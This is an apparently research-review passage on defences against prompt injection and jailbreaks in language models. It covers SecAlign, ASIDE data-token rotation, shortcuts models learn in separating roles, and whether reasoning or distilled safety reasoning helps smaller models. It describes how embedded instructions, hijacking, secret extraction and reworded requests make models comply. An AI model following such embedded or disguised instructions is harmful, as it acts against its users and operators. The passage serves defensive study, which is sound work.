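Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-8B for treating embedded instructions as data. The model wrote several answers to each of 2,000 practice cases, and each answer earned 0.2 points for every criterion it met. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each answer's score with the average for its group. If four answers scored 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, the average would be 0.75, so training would make answers like the first two more likely and those like the last two less likely.

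| Arrangement | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|
| Task and text in one message | 54.0% | 66.0% |
| Task in a later message | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| Task in the operator's instructions | 60.0% | 75.5% |

The practice cases used only the first arrangement, so the gains in the other two show some generalisation. The largest gain was 15.5 percentage points. Scores on two general tests of instruction following also rose slightly. But the same procedure inserted the notes in both the practice and test cases, so Su and colleagues did not test whether the model would ignore an unfamiliar kind of embedded instruction.

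A moderate amount of training raised the larger model's average pass rate from 59% to 69%, slightly above the 66% of the untrained 0.6-billion-parameter model. Giving the smaller model the same training would show whether the gap returns.

### Teaching models to separate instructions from data

*SecAlign* (2024) teaches models a similar lesson, using pairs of answers to inputs that contain an embedded instruction. Training makes the model prefer the answer that does only what the user asked over the one that follows the embedded instruction. For the picnic email, the model would learn to prefer a summary over a reply to everyone.

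*Meta-SecAlign* (2025), an improved version, reports results for two Qwen models of very different sizes.

| | Qwen3-4B, before | After | Qwen3.6-27B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed | 43.3% | 42.3% | 89.7% | 87.6% |
| Embedded instructions followed, AgentDojo | 3.4% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 2.2% |
| Embedded instructions followed, InjecAgent | 3.3% | 1.7% | 22.9% | 2.3% |
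| Embedded instructions followed, SEP | 97.3% | 5.8% | 98.9% | 6.4% |

On the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, the larger model followed far more embedded instructions before training. Competence explains only part of this gap. Dividing each model's AgentDojo rate by the share of ordinary tasks it completed, a rough correction for competence, gives 8% for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. After training, the two models were within about 1.5 percentage points of each other on every row about embedded instructions. However, they belong to different generations of Qwen, so size isn't the only difference between them.

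A very low rate of following embedded instructions can be meaningless if the agent is weak. When *DefenseComposer* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B with no defence, the model followed none of the embedded instructions, but it also completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks. In one failed run, it wrote a plan instead of the structured command needed to open a file. The Meta-SecAlign version scored the same on both measures, so the test couldn't show whether the training had helped.

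#### Shortcuts in learning roles

A model can also pass such tests without learning source roles. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 using a published method for ranking sources. They inserted a sentence telling the assistant to set aside its restrictions. The assistant should ignore that sentence in a user's message but obey it in the operator's instructions. The fine-tuned model refused in 99.8% of cases when the sentence came from the user and in 99.2% when it came from the operator. Before fine-tuning, the figures were 100% and 74%. The training made the model less sensitive to who was speaking, and a test that put the sentence only in users' messages would have missed this.

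To find out what models learn instead, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples without attacks and tested it with attacks. They found that it used two shortcuts, the first of which was to rely on the type of task. The model treated tasks like grammar checking as instructions wherever they appeared, and swapping the operator's and user's text left its answers largely unchanged. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised the share of hijacking attempts it resisted from 33% to 72%.

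The model's second shortcut was to treat whatever came first as the operator's instruction. Its success rate on one simple attack fell from 100% to below 50% when general remarks preceded the real instruction. Inserting blank tokens, or changing only the numbers that mark each token's position, also gradually made it fail. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that untagged text at the start of a sequence registers as operator text.

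More varied examples reduced the position shortcut too, but Wang, Jiang and colleagues expect new shortcuts to replace the old ones. They preferred to make the real boundary easier to detect by leaving a gap of 256 or 512 in the position numbers between the operator's text and the user's. With the original training data, the gap raised Llama's resistance to secret extraction from 33% to 62% and Gemma 2 9B's from 70% to 92%. Resistance to hijacking rose less, from 33% to 37% in Llama and from 37% to 50% in Gemma.

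#### A separate form for data

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changed the architecture instead. Software marks each token as instruction or data. The model then rotates each data token's initial list of numbers by 90 degrees, two numbers at a time, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). This addresses the speaker account directly, because the same word enters the model in two different forms and the sender of an email can't control which one the model receives.

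They trained six pretrained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, without any attacks. Compared with the same training on the usual architecture, the rotation lowered the average rate at which the models followed embedded instructions on four test sets, from 14.7% to 4.9% on the easiest set and from 45% to 36% on one of the hardest. Nearly all of the drop on the harder set came from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, and the other four models' rates changed by 5 points or less. Chance also strongly affected the results, as Qwen3 8B's rate on that set had a standard deviation of 17 points across three runs of the usual architecture.

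The rotation affects behaviour, since a trained model followed embedded instructions almost twice as often when they were given the unrotated form. But a clear role signal isn't enough to stop a model from following them. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B separated instructions from data perfectly from the first layer, yet the model still followed 47% of the embedded instructions in the harder set. This looks more like a weak link between recognising the source and acting on it than confusion about who is speaking.

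### Reasoning before answering

On DistractionIF, step-by-step reasoning hurt the dense Qwen3 models, which use all their parameters on every token, and helped the mixture-of-experts ones. Total size can't explain the split, because models with 30 and 32 billion parameters moved in opposite directions. The family's published specifications count against three other explanations:

- **Active parameters** don't fit. The 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model uses 3 billion per token, well within the range of the dense models.
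- **Depth** doesn't fit, since that model's 48 layers fall between the 40 and 64 of the two largest dense models.
- **The broad type of post-training** doesn't fit. Distilled models appear in both groups, and so do models that went through all four stages.

Only architecture correlates with the results, but it may not be the cause. The comparison includes just three mixture-of-experts models, and the largest passed only 37.6% of cases without reasoning, which left it more room to improve. Training could also differ. For instance, Alibaba released the 80-billion-parameter model as separate thinking and non-thinking versions, so its two scores come from different weights.

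*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found a similar split with reworded requests. Reasoning helped gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.5-Air, all mixture-of-experts models, resist attacks. In the dense Qwen3-32B, reasoning multiplied the rate of harmful answers by 3.1 on one benchmark. Training is at least as good an explanation for this split as architecture, because OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to reason about its safety policies.

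Reasoning could help by turning a reworded request back into a plain one before the model decides, but only if the model acts on what it works out. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, followed 84% and 78% of past-tense requests. In summaries of their reasoning, the models sometimes acknowledged that a request might be harmful but still answered because it was about history, though their answers tended to be less specific.

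### What a small model inherits from its teacher

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains models to reason about safety rules before they answer. To pass this ability to a small model, researchers give a larger model a request with the relevant rules and record its reasoning and answer. They discard harmful answers and train the small model on the rest without showing it the rules. The small model might recognise disguises it has never seen if it learns the reasoning, but will probably recognise only familiar ones if it just learns when to refuse.

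*EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared student models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters that learned from the teacher's reasoning with ones that learned only from direct answers to the same harmful requests. Learning from reasoning lowered the rate of following disguised requests by up to 17% compared with direct answers. This supports the idea that students can inherit some of the teacher's ability to recognise such requests. But the method also searches for disguises that fool the student and trains it on 1,500 examples of them, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with those disguises.

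*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested more widely, with seven teachers and six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The three test sets did not overlap with the training data. The students learned to reason about safety, but some still gave harmful answers after doing so. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each request, many students that had failed on a single try gave safe answers more than half the time. So the students were often able to refuse but did so unreliably.

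Pathmanathan and Huang trace the harmful answers to what the student was like before this training. For an answer of L tokens, they measured

D = (1/L) Σ KL(student after training ‖ student before training)

KL measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ. Harmful answers had a lower D than safe ones, and the same pattern was even clearer in the activations. Choosing the one of the eight answers whose activations were least like the earlier model's reduced the rate of following disguised instructions by 28% to 35%, depending on the test set. The effect persisted after a further stage of reinforcement learning.

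This is weaker evidence of an inherited flaw than it seems. The training mainly taught students to reason and refuse, so compliant answers will tend to resemble the earlier model's. Choosing the least similar answer also lowered mathematics scores by about 8% and general knowledge scores by about 11%, perhaps because it favours refusals and other unusual answers.

The two studies disagree about whether smaller teachers are better. Shi, Wang and colleagues found that smaller reasoning models taught a 1.5-billion-parameter student better, as long as the teacher was not too weak, and suggest that small students can't follow very complex reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang found no simple relationship with the teacher's size. Their conclusion is safer, because Shi, Wang and colleagues compared teachers using only one student and 250 test prompts. If the following rate was around 30%, each measurement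 would have a margin of error of almost 6 percentage points. Weak teachers clearly did harm in Pathmanathan and Huang's larger study, where a 14-billion-parameter student taught by a 1.5-billion-parameter model lost about half of its general ability.

Distillation doesn't pass on safety automatically. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* found that models distilled only to improve their reasoning became less safe, whether or not they reasoned before answering.

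A more direct test would compare which requests each model fails on. If a student learned to recognize disguised requests the way its teacher does, the two should fail on the same ones. If it learned only to refuse familiar wording, it should still fail on the same new disguises as it did before learning from the teacher.

### Which strategies have been compared across sizes

Five strategies have results for at least two sizes of closely related models under one protocol.

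| Strategy | Account it addresses | Models | Which size gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several refusal signals | Weak link | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | Depends on the scale used |
| Tying harm to refusal | Weak link | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B; Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | Larger in Llama, smaller in Qwen |
| Preferring the user's task | Speaker | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.6-27B | Larger, which had more to gain |
| Rotating data tokens | Speaker | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | Larger, by 6.9 points to 3.2 |
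| Distilled safety reasoning | Surface cues, training | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 14B | Depended on the teacher |

Researchers have tested adversarial training, in which a model practises on attacks, across a broader range of model sizes, but on classification tasks such as spotting spam. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to become robust. If the same is true of refusal, training every model on the same number of examples would make small models less robust than large ones, even if they could catch up with more practice.

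The evidence for the remaining strategies is narrower. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained only GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense requests, and Su and colleagues rewarded only Qwen3-8B for ignoring embedded text. Researchers tested the gap in position numbers on two models of similar size. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) compared several forms of consistency training on five models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, but those two differ in family as well as size.

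Most of these experiments began with models that developers had already trained to refuse, so differences in that earlier training could still affect the results. The rotation experiment avoided this by starting from pretrained models, but it included none below 7 billion parameters.
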